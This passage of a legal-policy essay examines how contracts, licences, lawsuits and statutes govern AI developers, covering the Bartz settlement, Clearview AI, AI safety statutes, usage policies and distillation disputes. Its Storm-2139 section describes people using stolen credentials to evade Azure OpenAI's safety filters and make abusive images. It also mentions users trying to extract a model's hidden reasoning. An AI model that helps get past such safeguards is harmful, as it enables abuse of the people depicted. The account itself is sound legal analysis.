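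Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on July 20, 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she rejected objections that the sum was too low. She reasoned that the plaintiffs might have lost at trial, and that an enormous verdict could have run into constitutional limits on statutory damages for large classes. She therefore declined to treat the $72 billion as a realistic figure, though it had presumably made Anthropic more willing to settle.

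The case also got money to people who would never have sued on their own. Claimants came forward for 91.3 percent of the books, and courts treat far lower rates as normal. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded about $101.5 million. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), fees and expenses take about $122 million of the fund, or nine cents for every dollar that goes to authors and publishers. Shavell's estimate for the liability system as a whole was a dollar or more. The nine cents exclude what Anthropic spent on its own defence, but even with that included, the case probably cost less per dollar paid out than the system as a whole.

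Website owners could also bring a class action over scraping, but they would have more trouble than the *Bartz* plaintiffs keeping their claims in one case. Each site has its own terms, its own evidence that the scraper knew of them, and its own loss. In *Bartz*, a list of registered books determined who belonged to the class, and the Copyright Act set a common range of damages.

The list left out many authors because it covered only books that had a standard commercial identifier and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. According to Writer Beware, one of the main grievances is that the registration rule excluded many pirated books, sometimes because a publisher had failed to file a form. Publishers also take half of the payment for trade books whose contracts are still in force. Bloomsbury expects to share in the payments for 14,087 titles, which would bring it about $21 million.

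The court counted 350 valid requests to leave the class, covering 1,802 books. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own cases. Anthropic argues that their amended claims were filed after the three-year time limit, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs from social media to build a face search engine for police, has faced legal action under statutes on two continents. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. Anyone whose rights under the act are violated can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional.

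Clearview had billions of photographs in its database and faced claims it could never pay, so higher statutory damages would have made no difference. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a class settlement that gave the people whose faces Clearview had copied a 23 percent stake in the company, a stake the parties valued at about $52 million. Those people would therefore profit if Clearview sold more searches. More than twenty state attorneys general objected, partly because the deal did not stop Clearview's conduct.

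The Illinois law also shows that legislatures can scale back penalties they have set. In 2023 the state's highest court held that a violation occurs at every scan. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, had estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to employees who used its fingerprint readers. In 2024 lawmakers limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. Private plaintiffs can't amend contract rules as lawmakers amended this statute, though courts can't easily correct statutory damages that have become absurdly high.

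Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million when Clearview ignored its order to stop, and these fines total about €96 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it, so the regulators have had great difficulty collecting. An American website suing an American developer for breach of contract doesn't have this problem, because a California court can seize assets in California.

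### Licences and securities filings

Private parties have made their clearest financial gains from licences rather than judgments. Reddit told investors in February 2024 that it had signed data licences worth a total of $203 million over terms of two to three years, and that it expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. Its deal with OpenAI followed in May. Licensees pay for new posts every year and accept conditions on using them, whereas the *Bartz* settlement is a one-time payment for copies already made.

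The threat of a contract claim may have produced little of this money. Any developer that copied posts without permission also risked copyright suits from users. Reddit's control over its servers, and its decision in 2023 to start charging for data, may have mattered more than its chances in court. Statutes also limit these deals. In March 2024 Reddit disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was looking into its licensing of users' posts for AI training.

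Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public, and had to describe its legal risks in it. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that courts have not authoritatively settled how copyright doctrines apply to AI training. The same sentence lists "contractual interpretations of open-source licenses" among the unsettled questions. So Anthropic's lawyers consider licence claims like those of the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* serious enough to mention beside copyright, at least as a question a court might decide against the company.

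A risk factor in a securities filing is weak evidence that a company has changed its behaviour. Investors can sue over a risk that a company failed to disclose, so its lawyers have an incentive to list too many. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The section covers regulators as well as plaintiffs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes its warning about "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to the company's stance on safety.

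Two companies can keep a settlement secret, but securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose lawsuits and contracts that matter to its investors. The terms between hiQ and LinkedIn would have stayed secret if the companies had not asked for a public judgment. Reddit, by contrast, had to disclose the total value of its first licences in its securities filing.

### Orders to change conduct

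The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the original pirated files and the copies it had made of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). It did not require Anthropic to delete a model. One objector asked for a model to be deleted, and others wanted Claude to name its sources or Anthropic to stop training on scanned books, but the judge said these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had also represented that the two pirate libraries were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially, which, if true, removes much of the reason for deleting one.

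The settlement leaves the authors free to sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. That is somewhat of a deterrent, since a company that pirated another half a million books would face similar liability. But Anthropic's main change in conduct seems to have come before the lawsuit. Court documents showed that its staff had worried about the legality of the pirate libraries, and the company turned to buying and scanning printed books early in 2024, months before the authors sued. The settlement may have discouraged other developers more than Anthropic, but nobody has measured that effect.

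The FTC went further in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a company with a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and also the models and algorithms it had developed with them. It agreed to these terms, just as hiQ agreed to destroy its software, so neither case shows what a judge would order over a developer's objection. Everalbum was also a small company with a model of limited value, so deleting that model was a smaller step than deleting a leading chatbot would be.

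The power to order deletion has a firmer legal basis in Europe, at least on paper. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, advised in December 2024 that a regulator may order a developer to erase a dataset or, if necessary, a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. Regulators have so far preferred less severe measures. After Italy's privacy authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service from the country, then returned with clearer privacy notices, an age check, and a form for opting out of having one's data used in training. In 2024, X promised the Irish regulator not to use certain European users' posts to train Grok.

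Clearview offers a nearly direct comparison, because the platforms it scraped also objected under their own terms. Twitter, Google, Facebook and LinkedIn demanded in early 2020 that it stop. Clearview kept scraping, and its collection grew from about 3 billion images to more than 30 billion by 2023. The American Civil Liberties Union also sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The 2022 settlement barred Clearview from giving most private businesses nationwide access to its face database and, for five years, from selling to any customer in Illinois, including the police.

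The comparison is a little unfair to contract law, since the platforms sent Clearview letters but did not take it to trial. They also had less reason to go to trial, because the photographs belonged to users, the scraping probably did little damage to the servers, and Clearview was not running a rival social network. The people in the photographs had a stronger complaint, and a statute gave them a claim even though they had no contract with Clearview.

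### Speed

Courts can act quickly when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction. eBay sued Bidder's Edge in December 1999 and won an injunction in May 2000. Amazon got an order against Perplexity in about four months but lost it on appeal. Claims for damages take longer. More than a year after suing Anthropic, Reddit was still arguing over whether it had a valid claim. hiQ and LinkedIn litigated for five and a half years.

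Statutory suits are not reliably faster. *Bartz* settled in about a year, partly because the judge had set an early trial, but final approval took almost another year. Anthropic is paying in instalments that run into 2027, and several appeals, most of them about lawyers' fees, may further delay the cheques. The main class action against Clearview took five years.

Regulators have been the fastest at getting developers to change their practices. X agreed to suspend its use of European posts within days of the Irish regulator's application to the High Court in August 2024, and OpenAI made its changes in Italy in four weeks. Neither authority had to prove damages or find a plaintiff with a contract. Quick results do not always last, however. Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, but went ahead in May 2025 after revising its notices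 and objection form.

Statutes also take time to pass and take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. Contract and trespass claims already existed when AI crawlers first visited websites. Judge-made claims have this advantage for any new kind of conduct, though they may fit it badly.

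### Who enforces the AI statutes

Three recent laws specifically target developers of advanced models. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever their makers are based, and places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful ones. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

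| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty for model developers | Private right of action | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | None for the public; employees can sue over retaliation | January 2026 |
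| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None | January 2027 |

The maximum penalties differ widely. For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, the same as the *Bartz* settlement. Matching that sum under California's SB 53 would take 1,500 violations, each fined at the maximum. If following its safety framework caused a month's delay, a developer could easily lose more from the delay than from California's largest fine for one violation, although it would also have to consider its reputation and its customers' reaction.

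These laws have little enforcement history. The Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, and the New York law has yet to take effect. In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. Because SB 53 has no private right of action, the group could complain to the attorney general or the press but could not sue, whereas a website that objects to scraping can file a lawsuit.

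The FTC has wider powers in one sense, because the ban it enforces on unfair or deceptive business practices covers companies of every size in almost every industry. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas are not findings that either company broke the law. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it has had more trouble recovering money for consumers. It usually relies on orders that bind a company for years, with fines for breaking them.

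The FTC's authority has some overlap with Reddit's case. The FTC could sue on behalf of the public over statements like the one Anthropic made about robots.txt. It could also compel documents before filing a complaint, while Reddit has to get past the demurrer first.

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that train with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year, whereas a contract claim can reach a start-up with one crawler if somebody sues it. Statutes and contract claims also govern mostly different conduct. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't address whether a developer may copy a website, and a website's terms don't address whether the developer's model could help someone build a weapon. Only the AI Act clearly covers both subjects, because it includes a duty concerning copyright.

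### How a statute can give terms force

EU law lets website owners bind scrapers that never agreed to their terms, which American contract law mostly does not. Under Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For material published online, the reservation should take an appropriate form "such as machine-readable means".

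Once a copyright owner has validly reserved its rights, the EU's exception for text and data mining no longer covers copying for commercial mining, which is then an infringement unless another exception or a licence applies. The owner doesn't need to show that the developer clicked to accept any terms or knew of them. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and the Commission can fine those that do not. Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, also promise to follow robots.txt.

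In New York, Judge Stein compared robots.txt to a sign on a lawn. Under the European rule, robots.txt can have legal effect even though it doesn't block access, because its purpose is to withdraw a permission.

Courts still have to decide which forms of reservation count. Recital 18 of the directive mentions a website's terms and conditions as a possible place for one, which suggests that a sentence in ordinary language might be enough. In a photographer's suit against LAION, a nonprofit that compiled image links and captions for AI training, a Hamburg trial court suggested in 2024 that software able to understand language could make such a sentence machine-readable. The appeal court took a stricter view in December 2025, at least for the technology available in 2021, when LAION did its copying. If the stricter view prevails, the many websites that ban scraping only in their terms will lose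 the benefit of the reservation.

The right to opt out of mining belongs to rightsholders, so a forum that holds only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts can't reserve the copyright in them. X faced a similar difficulty in *Bright Data*. The forum might still be able to reserve the EU's database right, which Article 4 also covers and which the forum may own. A platform with an unprotected database would have to rely on contract, as Ryanair did. The directive voids contract terms that block mining by research organisations, but it does not protect commercial mining in the same way, so a developer that has accepted a site's terms may be unable to rely on the exception.

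SB 53 applies a similar principle in a different field. The developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise the developer for not following it, even though nobody could enforce the framework as a contract. The state can do so only if the attorney general decides to act.

### What federal displacement would leave

The US government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The White House's recommendations to Congress, published in March 2026, would override state AI laws that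 impose undue burdens but let states keep their generally applicable laws.

Such an exception would probably preserve contract, trespass and unjust enrichment law, which apply to everyone. The laws most clearly displaced would be SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which specifically target AI developers. Private claims could then make up a larger share of the law that developers face, even though nobody had strengthened those claims.

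Whether a federal AI law blocked private claims would depend largely on its wording. When Congress overrides state "requirements", the Supreme Court has usually read the word to include common-law duties, as it did for medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). When Congress overrode a state "law or regulation" on boat safety, the Court held in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) that a victim's family could still sue under the common law, though that statute also had a clause preserving such suits. A federal AI law that overrode state "requirements" without such a clause could block an ordinary negligence claim against a developer, and perhaps a trespass claim.

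Contract claims can also survive when federal law blocks claims under state statutes. In 1978 Congress barred states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes and services. Frequent flyers later sued American Airlines for reducing the value of miles they had already earned. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) the Supreme Court threw out their claim under the Illinois consumer fraud statute but let the contract claim continue, because it only held the airline to its own promise. In 2014 the Court rejected a claim under the implied duty of good faith because state law imposed that duty whether or not the parties wanted it.

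If courts applied that reasoning to a federal AI law, the contract claim would be the most likely of Reddit's five claims to survive, provided that Anthropic did agree to the terms. Trespass, unjust enrichment and interference with contract rest on duties that the state imposes, so their survival would depend on whether a judge thought a general rule about servers or property was related to AI. The unfair competition claim is the most similar to the consumer fraud claim that failed in *Wolens*, and it is the one that would hold Anthropic to its public statements about robots.txt.

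## Usage policies, licences and contracts as safety rules

AI developers sometimes break the terms that limit what they may take from websites. They also write terms of their own, which limit what customers may do with their models, often for safety reasons. If courts enforced these limits, private law could restrain the misuse of AI without a new statute.

### What developers forbid

Most large developers have a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept when they open an account. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compares the policies of several companies, which had much in common, including bans on harassment, impersonation, sexual content and harm to children. OpenAI's January 2024 policy, for example, barred customers from using its services to "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property".

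Some developers release a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. These developers put their rules in a licence. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 forbids using it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Another licence, in the OpenRAIL family, which combines open release with limits on use, forbids using the model to give medical advice.

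Other clauses protect the developer's business. OpenAI's March 2023 terms barred customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Meta put a similar ban in its Llama 2 licence and dropped it a year later for Llama 3.1.

AI developers mostly enforce their rules by closing accounts, which doesn't require a court's approval. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. A company can close an account only if it runs the model and notices the violation. Its safeguards may not block violations, since Henderson and Lemley report that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice that the companies' own policies restricted.

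Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can rely only on the law. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model. It eventually gave up because copies kept spreading and people began to contest the notices.

Developers and policymakers have both relied on usage policies and licences as safety rules. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits. California went further in its AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of certain systems to build in hidden labels that identify output as AI-made. A developer that licenses such a system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the labelling feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed the feature.

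### Henderson and Lemley's argument

A software licence usually gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so the owner can permit copying on certain conditions and sue people who copy the program without meeting them. If nobody owns the copyright in something, a licence for it can't be enforced this way.

Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers probably own neither their models' outputs nor the weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, which most output lacks, and developers generally assign any rights they do have to the user. The weights also come from an automated process, and their purpose is functional. A developer could argue that its weights are a protected database of the training data, but this would be awkward if it tells judges in copyright cases that its model rarely or never contains copies of the works it was trained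 on.

Without copyright, the developer needs a contract claim, and copyright preemption may defeat it, as it defeated X's copying claims against Bright Data. A contract also binds only people who dealt with the developer. Suppose a student with an OpenAI account posts 50,000 of ChatGPT's answers online, and a company that has never had an account trains a model on them. The student may have broken OpenAI's terms, but the company never agreed to them. A judge might also refuse to enforce a ban on building competing models because it restrains competition in violation of antitrust law.

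Henderson and Lemley also doubt that trespass to chattels, the CFAA or the DMCA would help developers much. They conclude that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict them. They would be glad to see bans on competition fail, but they accept that bans on harassment and other abuse could fail for the same reasons. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, even though people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without consent.

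Their preemption argument is weaker for some clauses than for others, as they acknowledge. Training on a model's output means copying it, so a ban on such training resembles a copyright owner's right to control copying. Copyright law doesn't regulate how people treat each other, so it is less likely to preempt a ban on harassment.

The harassment clause has a different weakness. Even if the licence is perfectly enforceable, the remedies give the developer little reason to sue. If someone downloads an image model and makes sexual pictures of a classmate, the classmate usually can't sue under the licence, because it is between the developer and the user. The developer can sue, but it has lost almost nothing. It could ask for an injunction and a token sum, but it would face a public trial about what its model can produce.

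### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft did go to court, in December 2024. It sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a group that it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and resold that access. Users then made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February, names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It makes seven claims:

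| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| CFAA | The defendants entered its computers without authorisation |
| DMCA section 1201 (two claims) | They got past the controls on its software and supplied others with the tools to do so |
| Lanham Act, the federal trademark law | They spread images whose hidden data named Microsoft as the source |
| RICO, the federal racketeering law | They ran an organised scheme of fraud |
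| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | They used its computers without permission, costing it time and money and burdening its systems |
| Interference with contract, under Virginia law | They drained the accounts of its paying customers |

Microsoft did not claim breach of contract. The defendants got access with other people's credentials, so they may never have accepted its terms. Microsoft mentioned its terms in the complaint mainly to show how harmful the images were. Seven of the defendants were users it had not yet named. It accused four of them of making images that its terms prohibited, but conceded that the other three did not appear to have made any prohibited content. It brought the same claims of unauthorised access against all seven, and could have brought them against someone who used a stolen credential to make harmless images.

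The DMCA claims are the most relevant to safety. Microsoft says that it owns the copyright in its filtering software, and that by evading the filters the defendants gained access to parts of its software otherwise closed to them. If a court accepted this, a defendant could owe $200 to $2,500 each time they evaded a safety filter. Microsoft counted at least 2,500 violations, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. The theory is untested, and it could be used against a paying customer who got round a filter to study it.

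Microsoft asked for damages, the defendants' profits, a permanent injunction, and an order taking the group's websites and software out of its control. The judge quickly granted some of these requests. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let the company seize a website essential to the operation. The choice of court probably helped, because the organisations that run the .org and .net domains are in Reston, Virginia, so a judge there can act against a website whose owner lives in Iran. Microsoft also said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. The lawsuit does not appear to have reached a final judgment.

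Microsoft regards the suit as a powerful deterrent because members of the group discussed the case online and some suspected members emailed its lawyers to blame others. They clearly noticed the suit, but it is less clear whether they or anyone else stopped. Microsoft states in the complaint that it had ended the use of the stolen credentials by replacing them in September 2024, three months before it sued.

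Microsoft's case is still the strongest evidence against Henderson and Lemley's doubts about trespass and the CFAA, because a developer used those claims and got an order within weeks. But Microsoft was suing people who had broken into a locked system, which is the conduct Congress had in mind when it wrote the CFAA. The company had used similar complaints against hackers for years. In its *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia acted on a complaint that already combined the CFAA, trademark law and trespass to chattels. In another case, the same court's *Order* (2021) gave Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction after the defendants failed to answer, so nobody contested its legal theories. This approach would not work against a customer who misuses an account he opened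 himself, and it would not help the developer of a downloadable model.

### Meta and the "nudify" advertisements

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK in Hong Kong. The company is behind CrushAI, a group of "nudify" apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. Meta alleged that the company kept buying advertisements on Facebook and Instagram after Meta had removed earlier ones and blocked its accounts. Meta asked the court to ban the company from advertising on Meta's platforms, and put its own costs at about $289,000.

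This dispute suits contract law much better than Microsoft's. An advertiser accepts Meta's terms to buy space, and the terms plainly forbid this kind of advertisement. The defendant was an identifiable company in Hong Kong, where the American rule on copyright preemption doesn't apply. But Meta was enforcing rules about its own advertising space, so a complete victory would leave the apps running and free to advertise elsewhere, though harder to find.

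Public authorities have acted against the images directly. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of several nudify websites under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that some had adapted open models to make the pictures. The developers of those models had not sued. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Henderson and Lemley recommended this division of work. A victim can use the statute without a contract with the website, the app or the developer of the model.

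### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but their terms forbid competitors from distilling them. Developers should have more reason to sue over this breach than over any other, because they bear the loss.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers in breach of its terms. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it through resellers who spread the traffic over thousands of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, almost half of MiniMax's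 traffic switched to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba, in a letter to US lawmakers, of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*). Three US security agencies made similar allegations against Chinese companies in September (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

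No developer appears to have sued. In February, Anthropic listed its responses as better detection, stricter checks on new accounts, changes to make Claude's answers less useful for training, and sharing information with other companies and the authorities. In July it asked the government for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By October it had added more technical safeguards, including a limit on users' ability to edit conversation history, according to Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

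Anthropic hasn't said why it chose not to sue, but there are several good reasons. Whoever opened the accounts had to accept the terms, so the contract claim is stronger than most. But the resellers may have opened them, and Anthropic would then have to prove that the resellers acted for the Chinese companies. It would also struggle to collect money from a company whose assets are in China.

Damages are another problem. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, each exchange would cost three cents and 16 million would cost $480,000, some or all of which the distillers may already have paid. Their main benefit is the training runs and research they could skip, but contract damages are based on Anthropic's loss, and Anthropic would have to prove how many customers it lost because a rival's model had improved.

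If Anthropic asked a court to enforce its ban on training against distillers, it would also risk undermining its own defence against Reddit. In that case, Anthropic argues that copyright law overrides a website's terms when the website doesn't own the content. A distiller could make almost the same argument, since Anthropic assigns to its users whatever rights it has in Claude's outputs. A judge could distinguish the cases because the distillers allegedly used fake accounts, while Reddit's case doesn't depend on any. Even so, Anthropic has reason to be careful because it gathers training data from other people's websites.

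Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that private defences cannot change the incentives of Chinese developers, who gain a lot from distillation and pay little for it, so only the US government can impose large enough costs. That fits the record so far. But a US developer also gains from describing a commercial loss as a threat to national security, because the government then pays for enforcement. Just Security itself notes that the debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that the public record doesn't show how much any Chinese developer depends on distillation.

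### A bill that relies on the developers' terms

Congress has considered backing those terms with sanctions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in April, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also get round access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs for training. The definition excludes training that complies with the owner's terms.

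Under the third condition, a developer can decide what counts as an attack by editing its terms. Meta's licence change between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 shows how quickly such a rule can disappear, although the bill covers only closed models. Suppose a graduate student in Paris pays for an ordinary account under her own name and trains a small model on the answers. If the terms forbid this, she fits the bill's definition of an attacker, and the definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who conducts an attack, whatever the country. The government would be unlikely to pursue her, but the text as introduced would allow it. If the developer deleted the clause, the same conduct would no longer count as an attack under this condition.

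The penalties would be much heavier than contract damages. The State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers, and the government could then put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, or freeze their property in the United States. The developer would not need to prove a loss, and courts would not need to decide whether copyright law overrides the developer's terms.

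*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, relays experts' objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they vary from company to company and change often. The experts would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, a definition that would still cover everything Anthropic alleged in February but would leave out the student. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names.

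The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22 without objection. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered similar text in the House as one division of a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another bipartisan bill, which would have a federal standards agency help companies defend themselves.

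### Anthropic and the defence department

A negotiated contract avoids most of Henderson and Lemley's objections because both sides know the terms and have lawyers, and the buyer deals directly with the developer. Anthropic's contract with the US defence department, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, seemed a good place for safety rules. Anthropic would not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

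The department did not object in principle to buying models under contract terms, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to require suppliers to permit any lawful use. Officials said the law already governed surveillance and weapons and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with what AI made possible, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without people. It refused to drop the limits by the February 27 deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

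Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers and punished the company for its opinions. It did not sue for breach of contract. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the company's challenge.

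The contract let Anthropic refuse to widen the permitted uses, and the department could not simply order it to agree. But the contract did not stop the department from buying elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified systems within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the department's formula of all lawful purposes and relied partly on existing law for the limits. It added more explicit language on surveillance a few days later, after criticism from its own staff and others.

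A limit in one supplier's contract therefore protects the public only while rival suppliers insist on similar limits or the buyer cannot easily switch. A statute forbidding the same use would bind the department whichever company it bought from. The officials' objection to a private veto also has some force, because nobody elected Anthropic. Critics make the same complaint about lawsuits that set policy. But Anthropic was deciding what it would sell, which companies normally may do, and Congress had not passed the restrictions the company had requested.

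### The artificial general intelligence clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and billions more later, and received rights to use OpenAI's technology. Those rights did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

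The clause's exclusion of AGI was meant to keep a commercial investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI's founders had promised to develop for the benefit of humanity. But it also gave each company a financial interest in how AGI was defined. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, because it would then be free of its largest investor's claims, and Microsoft would gain if OpenAI never declared it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That test does not measure whether a system is dangerous.

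OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their deal in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails. This removed the exclusion of post-AGI models, which was supposed to matter most, but a declaration of AGI would still affect Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to some research. In April 2026 the companies amended the deal again so that payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

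The independent panel was an improvement because it took the decision away from a company with billions of dollars at stake. But the two companies had rewritten a safety rule when it suited them both. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities and corporations in those states. The clause was supposed to protect the public but gave them no right to object to the change.

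### What the terms cost researchers and critics

A researcher has to ask a model for harassing messages to check whether it refuses to write them. Developers' usage policies often forbid such requests whatever the reason, so people who test safeguards can lose their accounts or receive legal threats. In September 2024, OpenAI warned users that it might ban them for trying to make a new model reveal its hidden reasoning. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, had a clause warning users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers were then investigating whether such models reproduce copyrighted pictures, and Henderson and Lemley report that Midjourney removed the clause after they complained of its chilling effect.

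X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate is the clearest example of a company using its terms of service against a critic. The centre, a campaign group, had published reports that hate speech was spreading on X and that the company failed to act on most posts reported to it. In July 2023 X sued, alleging that the centre had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and had used another organisation's login to access a social media analysis tool. X claimed at least tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

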